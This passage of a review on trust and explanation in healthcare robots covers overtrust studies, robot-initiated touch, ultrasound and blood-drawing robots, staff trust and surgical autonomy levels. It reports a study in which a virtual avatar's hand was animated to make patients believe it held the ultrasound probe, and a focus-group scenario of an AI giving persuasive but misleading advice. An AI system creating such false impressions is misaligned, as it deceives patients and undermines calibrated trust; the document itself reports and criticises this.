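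An experiment can detect this difference only if the robot is sometimes wrong and the researchers separately count the errors that people accept. If the robot is always right, any increase in reliance looks beneficial.

### A disagreement about medication

In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a robot may be wrong. In their online study, 176 people watched a video of Furhat, a talking robot head, acting as a family's healthcare assistant. The robot announces that it is 4 p.m. and time for the user's medication, but the user remembers it being due at 5 p.m. When the user questions this, a less transparent version gives no clarification, while a more transparent one explains itself and provides its records. Participants then put themselves in the user's place.

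Of the 176 participants, 113 chose the robot's time and 53 chose the user's. About 59% of those who saw the more transparent robot followed it, compared with 69% of those who saw the less transparent one. That difference was not statistically significant, but a study of this size would miss a real 10-point difference more than half the time. Trust ratings hardly differed between the versions.

Transparency did change whom people blamed. Half of those who saw the less transparent robot thought the user had probably made a mistake, such as misremembering the time, and only 5% thought somebody else had changed the robot's information. With the more transparent robot, 22% blamed the user and 35% suspected that another person, such as a partner or child, had changed the information. Among people who blamed the user, 87% followed the robot, compared with 34% of those who thought somebody had altered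 its information. However, participants chose a time before they gave a reason, so some may have picked a reason to fit their choice.

Wang and colleagues see a tendency towards overtrust in these results. Most participants chose to follow the robot, but that is weak evidence of overtrust, because people do forget when to take their pills and the video doesn't show who was right. It is more worrying that 16 of the 35 people who blamed a fault in the robot or its settings still followed it. However, nobody was taking a real pill, and participants who wanted to check the packet or call a pharmacist could only choose "other".

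The trust questionnaire would have been a poor guide to what people did. Those who followed the robot rated its performance 4.68 out of 7 on average, and those who went with the user's memory rated it 4.25, a difference that was not significant.

### Persuasive but poorly understood

Zhong and colleagues found a clearer effect on people's opinions in a video study with 147 mothers. In the videos, the robot Pepper screens a pregnant woman, Mary, for depression and recommends that she see a doctor, but she refuses. In the more transparent version, Pepper tells Mary that she scored 13 out of 30 on a questionnaire, that it usually refers women who score 10 or more, and that it also took her tone of voice into account. It also shows a chart of how much each of her answers in a phone app contributed to its first assessment. In the less transparent version, Pepper is vague about its reasons and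 shows a picture of the stages of pregnancy.

Mothers who saw the more transparent version agreed less with Mary's refusal, by 0.46 standard deviations. They were also more likely to say it was clear how the robot had reached its recommendation. Both results come from an exploratory analysis. The main analysis compared four versions of the video. Agreement differed overall, but no pair of versions differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

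But when asked what the robot had used for its prediction, only 28 of the 75 mothers who had heard about the tone of voice mentioned it, as did 2 of the 72 who hadn't. Mothers mentioned the depression questionnaire in 64% of answers about the more transparent robot and 71% of answers about the other one. Some may have understood more than they wrote down, but the explanation seems to have made the robot more convincing without teaching them much about how it worked.

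That was probably good in Mary's case, because seeing a doctor was sensible advice. Zhong and colleagues didn't test a bad recommendation, so it's unclear whether the same chart would have helped persuade people to accept one. As in the medication study, the standard trust scales showed no significant difference between the versions.

### Following a robot through smoke

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the best-known experiment on overtrust. Paul Robinette and colleagues recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, to follow an "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which makes this a Wizard-of-Oz study. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. The team then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. When the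 volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit they had come in by.

All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had just watched it get lost. With so few participants, the true rate could be as low as 87%, which is still high. In smaller follow-up tests, people also followed the robot after an experimenter had told them it was broken. They began to question it only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some headed for a dark room blocked by furniture.

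The experiment doesn't prove that humans will follow a robot anywhere, though people often cite it as proof. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the volunteers may have felt no real danger, wanted to be polite or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. Following it was also not obviously foolish, because a robot that is bad at finding a conference room can still have correct information about an emergency exit, and in the main experiment there was an exit where it pointed.

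In the same team's earlier virtual experiments, however, people did not follow a robot that had performed badly, as Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) note in *The Development of Overtrust*. They suggest that a sense of danger may increase trust, perhaps because people want to hand over responsibility. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) treats the overtrust as established but acknowledges that the earlier work left many factors unexplored. In a simulation described in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), people had to choose between following a robot and joining groups running to a different exit. Most followed the crowd, an option the volunteers in the smoke did not have. Hospital patients may likewise be influenced more by what the staff do than by what a robot tells them.

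The more general problem is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other information, even when the other information is correct. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone acts on bad advice, as when a nurse accepts the wrong tube. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, as when a clinician doesn't realise that an ultrasound robot skipped a joint because it reported a complete scan. Explanations are more likely to help with errors of commission, because a robot can't explain a skipped joint it hasn't detected. Making people accountable for the accuracy of their decisions has reduced automation bias in some experiments, but adding a second person doesn't reliably help, since teams have missed automation failures as often as individuals.

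### What the meta-analyses found

Atf and Lewis found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218), which accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. This is equivalent to a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between two groups of equal size, close to the effect on moral trust in the TOROS videos and about half the effect on performance trust.

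The narrow interval describes the average, but the studies differed a good deal. About 78% of the variation in their results reflected real differences between them rather than chance. Given the spread that Atf and Lewis report, the true correlation in a particular setting could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.37. The studies cover AI in general, from decision trees to neural networks, so the average for robots could be different. The paper also describes its sources inconsistently, saying that the analysis excluded qualitative studies but that 30 of the 90 studies measured trust through methods such as interviews and observation.

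*Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) found that people who were more satisfied with a robot's explanations also trusted it more. The correlation was strong in all three of the experiment's conditions, but it doesn't show that explanations cause trust. Good explanations may have built trust, or people who liked the robot may have given it high marks for everything.

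The link from explanation to reliance is weaker still. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (2026) surveyed AI users and estimated how strongly their answers on one topic were associated with their answers on the next. The path from explainability through understanding to trust had a strength of 0.135, and the path from trust through calibration to reliance had 0.378. Multiplying them gives 0.051 for the whole chain, so people who rated explainability one standard deviation higher would report only about a twentieth of a standard deviation more reliance by this route. The survey was done only once, so it can't show that any step causes the next.

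Meta-analyses of human performance are no more encouraging. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) found that people did better with explained AI advice than with no AI, but only slightly better than with AI advice without explanations. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* pooled ten studies of automated systems and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average.

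How well a robot works may matter more for trust than how well it explains itself. In an online study by Christoforakos and colleagues, 155 people watched the robot Pepper guess which of three shells hid an object. People trusted it more when it was right three times out of four than when it was right once. They had seen how often it was right, so in this simple case their trust moved in the right direction without any explanation.

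### Do explanations help people catch errors or just persuade them?

One reading of this evidence is that explanations help people judge a robot. The medication study gives this some support because, after hearing the robot's explanation, many more people suspected that somebody had altered its information. The depression-screening study better fits the opposing view, that explanations mainly make a robot more convincing, whether or not it is right.

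Better performance doesn't show that people trust an aid the right amount. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had people use an imperfect automated aid to avoid collisions between ships in a simplified simulation. Those who learned beforehand which information the aid used followed its advice more and performed better. They may have learned when to trust the aid. But if its advice is usually good, following it more often improves the average score even when people get no better at spotting its mistakes. Reassuring explanations had the same effect on the invented ward.

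How much explanations help depends mostly on whether wrong actions come with worse explanations than right ones. Suppose that, among the same 100 actions, the explanation sounds convincing for 81 of the 90 right actions but only 3 of the 10 wrong ones. A nurse who hears a convincing explanation can be 96% sure that the action is right, because 81 of 84 are. She should stop and check the 16 actions with unconvincing explanations, where she could catch 7 of the 10 errors. If a language model makes all 100 explanations equally convincing, they no longer help her tell right actions from wrong ones. Each action still has a 90% chance of being right, although she may well feel surer.

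So it helps if people can check an explanation against something other than the robot. A nurse can check "I took this tube because its label says bed nine" by reading the label, but has no easy way to check "the image matched my training data", even if it is true. In the medication study, if a record showed that someone changed the time on Tuesday, the user could ask the family about it.

People also need time to check what a robot tells them. The user in the medication video had an hour between the two times, and Mary could have thought about the appointment for days. The volunteers in the smoke had a few seconds and no way to find out whether the back exit was open. An explanation can do little except persuade when people have so little time, so a robot arm should explain what it is going to do before it starts moving towards a patient.

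Feedback seems to help as well. A reanalysis of experiments on human–AI decisions found that when participants learned after each decision whether it had been right, explanations tended to go with better results than either the person or the AI achieved alone. Without that feedback, explanations were strongly linked to worse results. Hospitals often can't provide feedback this quickly. A nurse may never hear that the laboratory rejected a specimen, and then she can't learn which of the robot's explanations to believe. Her trust may also change after a single visible failure, whatever the robot's overall record.

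Giving people some control over what the robot does may be more useful. *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot* (Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid, 2025) found that when people and a robot disagreed over how to do a task, people trusted the robot more if they had more control, while its explanations had no significant effect. More control doesn't guarantee better judgement, but it lets people act on their doubts. If the robot shows the nurse the label and doesn't leave with the tube until she confirms it, she has a reason to look, time to do so and a way to stop the robot.

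## What should a robot tell a patient it is about to touch?

Nurses and doctors usually tell patients what they are going to do before touching them, and patients find this helpful. In *From anticipatory fear to relational trust*, a qualitative study of gynaecological examinations in Turkey, one woman said she felt much calmer when the doctor explained each step, because she knew what was coming. Another said that talking during the examination took her mind off the discomfort. Women in *Pregnant Women’s Experiences of Obstetric Abdominal Ultrasound* also felt calmer and more in control when clinicians explained things and responded to their worries.

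Explaining each step gives a patient information, while chatting mainly distracts her. A robot could do both, but people may not respond to a machine's voice as they do to a nurse's. In one experiment where a robot actually touched people, those who heard it speak beforehand felt more agitated than those who didn't.

### The robot that wiped people's arms

In *An Investigation of Responses to Robot-Initiated Touch in a Nursing Context* (Chen, King and colleagues, 2013), a human-sized robot called Cody wiped the forearms of 56 students at Georgia Tech. Each student lay in a hospital bed in a mock hospital room. They knew the robot would act out nursing tasks, but not that it would touch them.

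Cody's hand was a flat plastic paddle with a piece of towel on the underside. It took about 7 seconds to reach the forearm and another 7 to wipe 14 centimetres one way and back, then withdrew. It pressed with an average force of 2.4 newtons, about the weight of a 250-gram pack of butter.

The movement was the same for everyone. The researchers varied the purpose the robot gave and whether it spoke before or after the touch, which made four groups of 14:

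| Purpose | Robot speaks before the touch | Robot speaks after the touch |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | "I am going to rub your arm. I am going to clean you." | "I have rubbed your arm. I have cleaned you." |
| Comfort | "Everything will be all right, you are doing well." | The same sentence |

In all four groups the robot added that the doctor would be there shortly.

People viewed the touch more favourably when its purpose was cleaning rather than comfort. Of the 28 people in the comfort groups, 10 agreed that they would have preferred the robot not to touch their arm, compared with 1 of the 28 in the cleaning groups (p = 0.004 for the difference in ratings). The cleaning groups also rated the touch as more necessary, at 4.8 out of 7 against 2.9. Both differences remained significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. All 56 people still let the robot wipe their arm a second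 time.

The paddle, path and force were the same, so the physical contact can't explain the gap. Chen and colleagues cite similar findings about human nurses, including a study in which older patients were comfortable with a nurse's touch only when it was part of a task and on the arm or shoulder.

People who heard the robot speak before it touched them rated their arousal, or how stirred up they felt, higher than those who heard it afterwards (p = 0.002). The researchers had expected a warning to help. Arousal was the only one of 11 outcomes that the warning significantly affected after correction. Before correction, the warned groups also reported less positive emotion and a stronger wish that the robot had not touched them.

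### Why the warning may have failed

Chen and colleagues suspect that the voice startled people. The robot had been still and silent for at least two minutes before it spoke. Three people in the warned groups mentioned being startled, and one described a "thundering voice". The team concluded that designers should plan spoken warnings carefully, if they use them at all.

But the experiment doesn't show that warnings are bad. Half of the "warned" participants heard that everything would be all right, not that the robot was going to touch them, and that reassurance may be worrying when nothing has happened yet. Chen and colleagues found no significant sign that the effect of speaking first depended on the purpose, but groups of 14 are too small to rule that out.

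Skin conductance measurements, usable for 40 people, also suggest that the problem was surprise. Conductance rose by a similar amount at the robot's first action, whether that was speaking or reaching. In people who had already heard the voice, it didn't rise significantly further as the arm approached. Contact then raised it in every group, with no significant difference between people who had been warned and those who hadn't. When the robot spoke before reaching, the first surprise seems to have come from the voice instead of the arm. The slow reach was probably a warning in itself, though a patient lying on her side might not see it.

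Participants' suggestions are consistent with this. When the researchers asked how to make the interaction more comfortable, 15 of the 56 participants wanted a warning before the touch, and 11 of those were in the unwarned groups. Another 21 comments concerned the voice, mostly from people who had heard it before the touch. Arousal was low overall, averaging 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 9, so the higher ratings don't necessarily mean distress.

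Chen and colleagues also mention that hearing the robot state its intention may have made people apprehensive. Their design can't distinguish this from people being startled by the sound. A follow-up could have the robot chat with people for a minute before it announces the touch. If the warning still raised arousal, its content would be a more likely cause than the sudden noise.

The team excluded seven of the original 63 students, six because they misunderstood what the robot was doing and one because a software fault had spoiled the data. So almost a tenth of the students missed the robot's stated purpose, even though they were all native English speakers in a quiet room. The share could easily be higher among older patients with hearing loss, and a hospital can't exclude them.

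### Cleaning, comfort and who starts the touch

A later video study, *Physical Touch from a Robot Caregiver* (Mazursky, DeVoe and Sebo, 2022), supports the finding about purpose. It showed 163 people in the United States a robot examining a young man. In one scene the robot took his temperature, and in another it responded to his worries about migraines. Viewers rated the robot's touch as more appropriate for taking his temperature (7.3 out of 9) than for comforting him (4.5). The robot held his wrist in one scene and patted his arm in the other, so this is weaker evidence about purpose alone than the Georgia Tech experiment, where the movement never changed.

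The right tone depended on the robot. Viewers found Nao, a small humanoid, more competent when it sounded empathetic. They found Stretch, which looks like a machine, more competent when it sounded serious. A bare robot arm might therefore seem more competent if it said "I'm going to take your temperature" than if it expressed sympathy.

Comforting contact can still work when the person chooses it. In *Socially assistive robots in child healthcare*, children who took an active part in the robot's calming exercises trusted it more, and those who hugged it gave the highest trust ratings. Cody, by contrast, reached for people who were lying down and hadn't asked for comfort. A hospital that wants a robot to offer comfort could let patients initiate the contact.

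Cody's cleaning was itself pretend, since Chen and colleagues had designed a wipe that could pass for either cleaning or comfort. On a ward, though, a robot should state the real purpose of its touch and not call a comforting pat "cleaning". If it can't name a real purpose that the patient accepts, it shouldn't touch her.

### Robots that speak before contact

Research in Denmark also supports having robots announce what they are doing. It includes a 2018 paper by Kerstin Fischer, Hanna Mareike Weigelin and Leon Bodenhagen on medical robots, transparency and trust. In *On the importance of patient acceptance for medical robotic imaging*, Eilers, van Kemenade and colleagues (2023) summarise the Danish results as showing that communication can make a robot more transparent, which can increase trust. They draw a similar conclusion from *Trust in Medical Human-Robot Interactions based on Kinesthetic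 guidance* (Weigelin, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2018), a study of a robot that guides a patient's arm. People trusted the robot more when it spoke than when it communicated only through physical guidance.

Speech seems to matter more than gaze when a robot is about to insert a needle. *Effects of Gaze and Speech in Human-Robot Medical Interactions* (Diethelm, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed people about a blood-sampling robot. Respondents viewed it more positively when it used speech to make its actions clear, and more negatively when it only moved its eyes. A robot's gaze is useful in handovers, but a patient having blood taken already knows the needle is going into her arm and probably wants to know when. A survey can't show how people would react to a real needle, though.

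A robot's silence can be unsettling even when it doesn't touch anyone. One participant in *User Acceptance of a Home Robotic Assistant for Individuals With Physical Disabilities* found it "a bit creepy" when a robot bent down to take a blanket without saying anything. Another heard the robot behind them and wondered what it was going to do, then looked round and saw it lowering a blind. Neither was frightened, but a short announcement would have told them what the robot was doing.

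Eilers and colleagues tested a fuller conversation with 20 medical and computer science researchers in Munich. A robot arm carried an ultrasound probe to each person's neck under two conditions. In the silent condition, it approached without speaking. In the interactive condition, it introduced itself, asked whether the person had had a thyroid scan before and offered a high five. It then asked permission to approach the neck and waited for an answer. People had an emergency stop button.

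Average trust was 4.43 out of 5 with the interaction and 3.61 without it, and 19 of the 20 participants rated the interactive version higher. But three of the 16 statements on the trust questionnaire were about communication, such as "The robot communicates with people", so a talking robot was almost bound to score higher. If each of those three ratings rose by 2 points, the average would rise by 6 ÷ 16 = 0.375, nearly half the difference Eilers and colleagues found.

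The researchers also conclude that speech affected trust more than gesture did. They infer this from participants' comments and answers to individual statements, because the interactive version always contained both and so allowed no direct comparison. Heart rates during the approach were 3.1 beats a minute below resting with the interaction and 1.8 below without it, but most individuals showed little difference. The robot kept a two-centimetre safety margin from the neck, so these figures come from people waiting for contact.

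These results don't necessarily conflict with the Georgia Tech experiment, because the two robots spoke to people differently. The Munich robot talked with people before it came near them and didn't move until they agreed. Cody, the Georgia Tech robot, made a statement after a long silence and then reached out regardless of what the person thought. Speech may help when the patient already knows the voice and the patient's answer affects what the robot does, though none of these studies tested those two features separately.

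### An avatar that seems to hold the probe

In *Enhancing Patient Acceptance of Robotic Ultrasound through Conversational Virtual Agent*, another Munich team (Song, Pabst and colleagues, 2025) used a robot to scan the forearms of 14 people four times each. One scan used the robot alone. For the other three, participants wore a headset that showed a virtual woman in a doctor's coat. She greeted them, answered their questions using a language model, and told them when the scan was over. They could also tell her when to begin.

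Song and colleagues animated the woman's hand so that it appeared to hold the ultrasound probe and guide it over the arm. In fact, the robot's controller was guiding it. The three headset versions differed in how much of the real world people could see:

| Version | What the person saw | Avatar's hand visible on the probe during contact? | Average trust out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | Real room and robot | No avatar | 3.12 |
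| Augmented reality | Real room and robot, with the avatar added | Yes | 4.33 |
| Augmented virtuality | Virtual room without the robot, and a window showing the real arm | No | 4.29 |
| Virtual reality | Virtual room and body, without the robot | Yes | 4.06 |

Trust was significantly higher in all three headset versions than with the robot alone. Several participants mentioned the hand, saying that it "made me trust the system more". The ratings came from a version of the questionnaire that Eilers and colleagues used, so the same problem with the statements about communication probably applies.

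The experiment can't show how much of the increase came from the conversation and how much from the false impression that the avatar was in control. Every headset version had both, and let people decide when to start. In the version in the table's third row, a technical limitation hid the avatar's hand once the probe entered the window, yet trust was almost as high as in augmented reality. This suggests that people didn't need to see the hand throughout the scan. But the avatar still appeared to guide the probe on its way to the arm, and the two versions differed in other ways.

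To separate the two effects, researchers could use the same headset view in every scan and vary only whether the avatar talks and whether her hand is on the probe or in her lap. If trust were just as high when the avatar talked but kept her hands in her lap, hospitals would have no practical reason to use the illusion.

Whether or not a comforting fiction is permissible, the illusion is a poor basis for calibrated trust. A patient who thinks the avatar is holding the probe may assume that the avatar can see them wince and lift the probe away. The patient would then trust the robot too much, unless it could do the same.

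The avatar didn't measurably calm people. Song and colleagues measured heart-rate variability, the small changes in time between heartbeats, which tends to fall under stress. It didn't differ significantly between the versions during the scan (p = 0.33), so their conclusion that full virtual reality reduced physiological stress goes further than their results. But the team could have missed a real effect, because they had only 14 participants and used a test intended for separate groups of people, even though everyone tried all four versions.

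Hiding the robot also suited some people better than others. One participant who was new to robotic procedures was relieved to be able to ignore the robot. Several with experience in robotics disliked not being able to see it because they worried it might malfunction. Six of the 14 participants described themselves as very familiar with robotic procedures or expert in them, and few patients would say the same.

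People can feel safe and well informed during a robotic scan and still not prefer it to an ordinary one. In *Validation of a tele-robotic ultrasound system for abdomen and thyroid gland explorations*, a radiologist controlled the robot remotely and talked with the person being scanned. Of the 51 people who had abdominal scans, 48 agreed that they felt safe, and all 51 agreed that someone had answered their questions beforehand. Only 8 preferred the robotic scan, while 18 did not and 25 were neutral.

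### Anxious patients and serious diagnoses

Patients hear a robot's announcement in different states of mind. In *Patients' Trust in Hospital Transport Robots*, Schüle, Kraus and colleagues (2022) used text and video to introduce current hospital patients to a transport robot. More anxious patients were less willing to use it, and their lower trust statistically accounted for this link. Changing the robot's characteristics had no effect, but patients' existing attitudes to technology were associated with both their trust in the robot and their willingness to use it.

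The participants were real patients, but they judged the robot online, and it carries things rather than touching people. The study also can't show that reducing anxiety would make patients trust the robot. Still, it gives staff a reason to ask how a patient feels about the robot before it starts, since a standard introduction may not be enough for someone who is frightened.

Trust also depends on the medical situation. *The AI of the Beholder* (2025) describes two studies of healthcare robots, one in which 87 people only looked at them and another in which 177 had a consultation with one in virtual reality. In the consultation, trust depended on the diagnosis, the severity of the treatment, how competent the robot seemed, and the person's personality and attitudes, but not on the robot's appearance. Designers therefore can't assume that wording that works for a healthy student will work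 for someone awaiting a biopsy, or that a friendlier face will compensate if it doesn't.

### What trials with patients can add

The experiments by Chen, Eilers, Song and their colleagues involved 90 people in total, none of them recruited as patients. Mazursky and colleagues' viewers weren't patients of the robot either. Robots have drawn blood from several thousand patients, but the trials concentrated on whether the machines worked.

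The main trial published in 2026 tested Aletta, the blood-drawing robot made by Vitestro. It enrolled 1,633 patients at three outpatient departments in the Netherlands, according to the laboratory magazine CLP. The Pathologist reports that the robot succeeded at the first needle insertion 94.5% of the time. Lead author Luuk Giesen says in a Clinical Chemistry podcast interview, *Performance, safety, and patient experience of an autonomous robotic phlebotomy device* (2026), that 90% of patients found the procedure no more painful than an ordinary blood draw. For future blood draws, 82% preferred the robot or had no preference.

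These are encouraging results from people who had felt the needle. But Giesen is Vitestro's chief medical officer, the patients had agreed to try the robot, and the 82% includes those who didn't mind either way. The trial's registration, *Autonomous Blood Drawing Optimization and Performance Testing (ADOPT)* (2023), lists its purpose as evaluating performance and safety. The results can't show whether a different introduction would have made patients more comfortable or better at judging the robot.

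Giesen also mentions a Mayo Clinic study in which 86% of patients were willing or very willing to use the robot. Mayo Clinic's *A Study Of Patient Acceptance Evaluation For The Autonomous Robotic Phlebotomy Device* describes the version they saw as non-functional and non-invasive. The medical reference service epocrates points out that it isn't yet known whether patients would still be willing once a needle was involved.

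A few patients change their minds. *Clinical application of a fully automated blood collection robot* reports that 75 of 6,255 people who said they were willing to use a different robot later opted out for personal reasons. At that rate, a department that offers the robot to 500 willing patients a day would need staff to take over for about six of them.

### Timing, wording and a way to stop

The evidence best supports having the robot introduce itself early and state a practical purpose. The ultrasound arm could greet the woman with swollen knuckles as she sits down, so that its voice doesn't surprise her later. Before moving, it could say, "I'm going to rest the probe on your first knuckle to take a picture. It will press for about ten seconds. Are you ready?"

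That announcement is 24 words long and takes about 10 seconds to say at an ordinary 150 words a minute. Cody took only 7 seconds to reach a person's arm, so a robot that talked while moving could make contact before it finished the warning. It should finish speaking and wait for her answer before it moves. Repeating the whole announcement for ten joints would take over a minute and a half, so "Next knuckle" should be enough once she knows what to expect.

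Asking a patient whether she is ready means little if she can't refuse. Giesen says that patients should always be able to choose an ordinary blood draw, and a hospital could offer the same choice for scans. Aletta also gives patients some control over when it starts. The FDA, which authorised it in August 2026, says that either the patient or the supervisor presses a button to begin.

Patients cannot rely on a spoken request to stop a robot once it has started. Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Virtual Sonographer (IVS)*, tested a virtual assistant that let patients ask an ultrasound robot to pause or press less hard. The assistant carried out 85.7% of these requests, but the researchers played the patients themselves, and someone in pain might speak less clearly. It took an average of 0.94 seconds to recognise the words and generate a response. In that time, a hand moving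 at Cody's 4 centimetres a second would travel nearly 4 centimetres.

A stop button in the patient's free hand avoids both problems, provided she can press it. Aletta's needle detaches automatically if the patient moves too much. Neither safeguard would help someone with advanced ALS who can't press a button or pull away. Such a patient needs a switch she can operate, perhaps with her eyes or breath, or a person beside her watching for an agreed signal.

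That person can't always be the supervisor. The FDA allows one phlebotomist, a specialist in drawing blood, to oversee three Aletta devices at once, and Giesen expects supervisors to spend much of their time reassuring patients. If two patients get frightened at the same time, one will have to wait. So staff should show each patient how to stop the robot and let her try it before the arm comes near her. If the button doesn't work, or she doesn't know which one to press, staff can fix the problem before the probe touches her skin.

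## What do nurses and surgeons need to know about the robots they work with?

Staff who supervise a robot have to decide when to step in, and their decision depends partly on how much they trust it. Researchers have rarely measured that trust. In *Enhancing trust in healthcare robotics*, Müller, Islertas and colleagues (2026) searched three databases and found only three studies from 2015 to 2025 in which medical staff interacted with a real robot and reported their trust in it.

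### Three small studies of trust

The first study compared advice from a computer with advice from Nao, a small humanoid robot. The 17 American doctors and nurses who took part made about as many errors with the robot as with the computer and trusted both about equally, although they liked the robot more. Their trust rose when the advice was good, which hints that it was calibrated to the quality of the advice. Of the three studies, only this one has results on what staff did as well as how they felt.

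The second study took place in an Estonian nursing clinic, where staff worked with Temi, a wheeled robot with a screen. Beforehand, 11 of 20 staff called it trustworthy, 2 called it untrustworthy and 7 were unsure. Two weeks later, only five people answered the questionnaire; three called it trustworthy and two were unsure. That is too few answers to show whether the apparent rise in trust from 55% to 60%, or the fall in distrust from 10% to zero, was real. Three out of five is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and the two people who distrusted the robot may not have answered again.

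The third was a Wizard-of-Oz study in which 30 French hospital and nursing staff met Miroki, a robot with an animated face. They trusted it more when the researchers introduced it as a character rather than a machine, and even more when its face was expressive. Neither change made the robot better at its job, so the extra trust may well have been overtrust.

Each team wrote its own questionnaire, so nobody can combine the results. Only the Estonian team studied a robot in everyday use. Müller and colleagues are developing a ward robot to take blood and change wound dressings, but none of the three studies shows whether a nurse would notice that such a robot was about to make a mistake.

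### What intensive care nurses want to check

Nurses have clearer views on what they would need from a robot. *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement* (Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues, 2026) reports on seven focus groups with 38 intensive care nurses from two Istanbul hospitals. The nurses discussed five invented situations, including a robot helping a patient to move and an AI system giving persuasive but misleading advice.

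The clinicians wanted to check any recommendation against the patient before acting on it. One pointed out that the numbers on the monitor could be wrong, so the software might give bad advice without being able to detect the error. A robot that stops helping a patient to sit up should therefore name the reading that made it stop. If it says "his oxygen reading fell to 84%", the nurse can look at his colour and check whether the clip has slipped off his finger.

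The nurses also linked who should make decisions to who would be blamed for them. One said that if they followed bad advice and the patient came to harm, "We cannot blame AI." Another said that nurses question doctors' orders too, so they would hardly defer more to a machine. Several didn't want a robot to give medication on its own or enter a patient's room without a nurse, and one wouldn't trust AI with children at all. They were happier for robots to take over transport, paperwork and heavy physical work, provided a nurse could tell the robot to stop.

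These are expectations, because 35 of the 38 had rarely or never used AI for problems in intensive care. People can also misjudge what they would do, as the pilots who received false engine alerts did. A nurse who says in a focus group that she checks everything may check less at four in the morning, when the robot has been right all week.

Some of what staff need to know has to come from colleagues. In *Towards Considerate Human-Robot Coexistence*, Bai, Ding and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who had spent 14 weeks helping to design healthcare robots, two of them healthcare workers. Five of the nine wanted people to introduce the robots and explain what they were for. One of the healthcare workers had arrived "imagining robots doing everything" and became slightly less optimistic after considering constraints such as cost. Her view probably became more accurate, and hospital training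 should aim for that even if it lowers enthusiasm.

### When a ward robot stops for no obvious reason

A 2008 field study by Bilge Mutlu and Jodi Forlizzi found that staff on maternity units in an American hospital generally liked a delivery robot, while those on busier medical units were less tolerant of its interruptions. The hospital kitchen workers who had to adapt to their courier robots' changing routines had a similar problem. Neither study separates the work caused by unexplained behaviour from the work caused by having a robot in the way.

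A rough calculation shows why that would be worth measuring. Suppose a robot stops ten times in a shift, and each time a nurse spends 90 seconds walking over and working out what is wrong, for a total of 15 minutes. If the robot displays "waiting for the lift" at six of those stops, she can ignore them and the total falls to 6 minutes. The message saves time only if it is reliable, because a nurse who once finds the robot stuck behind a bin while displaying that message will start walking over again.

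### Levels of surgical autonomy

Surgeons need different information depending on how much of the operation the robot performs. A common scale, which Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed in 2017, has six levels:

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No autonomy | Copies the surgeon's hand movements | Whether the instruments follow her hands accurately and without delay |
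| 1: Assistance | Steadies or limits her movements, for example by keeping a tool out of a marked area | Where the limits are and when the robot is resisting her |
| 2: Task autonomy | Carries out a task she has chosen, such as a row of stitches | The next movement and how to stop it |
| 3: Conditional autonomy | Proposes plans for her to choose or approve | The alternatives, the robot's confidence in each and what the plan assumes |
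| 4: High autonomy | Plans and acts while a surgeon supervises | Which step it is on, when it will ask for help and what state the tissue will be in if she takes over |
| 5: Full autonomy | Operates without a human | Nothing during the operation, since nobody is there to use the information |

Most commercial surgical robots are still at level 0 autonomy, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a 2026 review. At this level, the surgeon knows the next step because she chooses it, and the instruments stop when she stops moving her hands.

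From autonomy level 2 upwards, the robot has to show the surgeon its next step early enough for her to object. She needs to see where the needle will enter and leave the tissue, because the word "suturing" is too vague to help her. She also needs to know when the robot is unsure, and a threshold set by conformal prediction could determine when it must ask her.

A surgeon and a robot sometimes share control instead of handing it over at a single moment. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* describes systems that blend the surgeon's commands with the robot's according to how certain the robot is. The surgeon's share of control can therefore change without her doing anything. If she pulls back and the instrument moves only half as far as she expects, she may not know whether it has caught on tissue or the robot is overriding her. The display should show who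 has control, and her command to stop should work however certain the robot is.

### SRT-H and its spoken corrections

The best-known recent step up this scale is SRT-H, a system from Johns Hopkins University. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *SRT-H* that it completed the clipping and cutting stage of a gallbladder removal without human help on all eight pig gallbladders they tested. The organs had been removed from the animals, and the system hadn't seen them in training. The stage involves 17 tasks, and the system took longer than a human surgeon would, according to Neuroscience News' *Robot Achieves Complex Surgery Autonomously Through AI Training*.

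Eight successes out of eight is a strong result for a first demonstration, but the true success rate could still be as low as 63%. Even a small failure rate also adds up over a long procedure. A robot that succeeded at each of 17 independent tasks 99% of the time would complete all of them only 84% of the time, unless it could recover from its mistakes.

SRT-H can recover, and it does so through language. The project page, *SRT-H* (2025), describes two neural networks that work in turn:

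1. The high-level network looks at the scene and writes a task instruction, a corrective instruction such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag that says whether a correction is needed.
2. If the flag is on, the low-level network receives the correction. Otherwise it receives the task instruction.
3. The low-level network turns that instruction into movements of the robot's arms.

The team trained the networks on about 18,000 demonstrations using more than 30 gallbladders. In some demonstrations, people deliberately caused a problem, such as a missed grasp, and then showed the robot how to recover.

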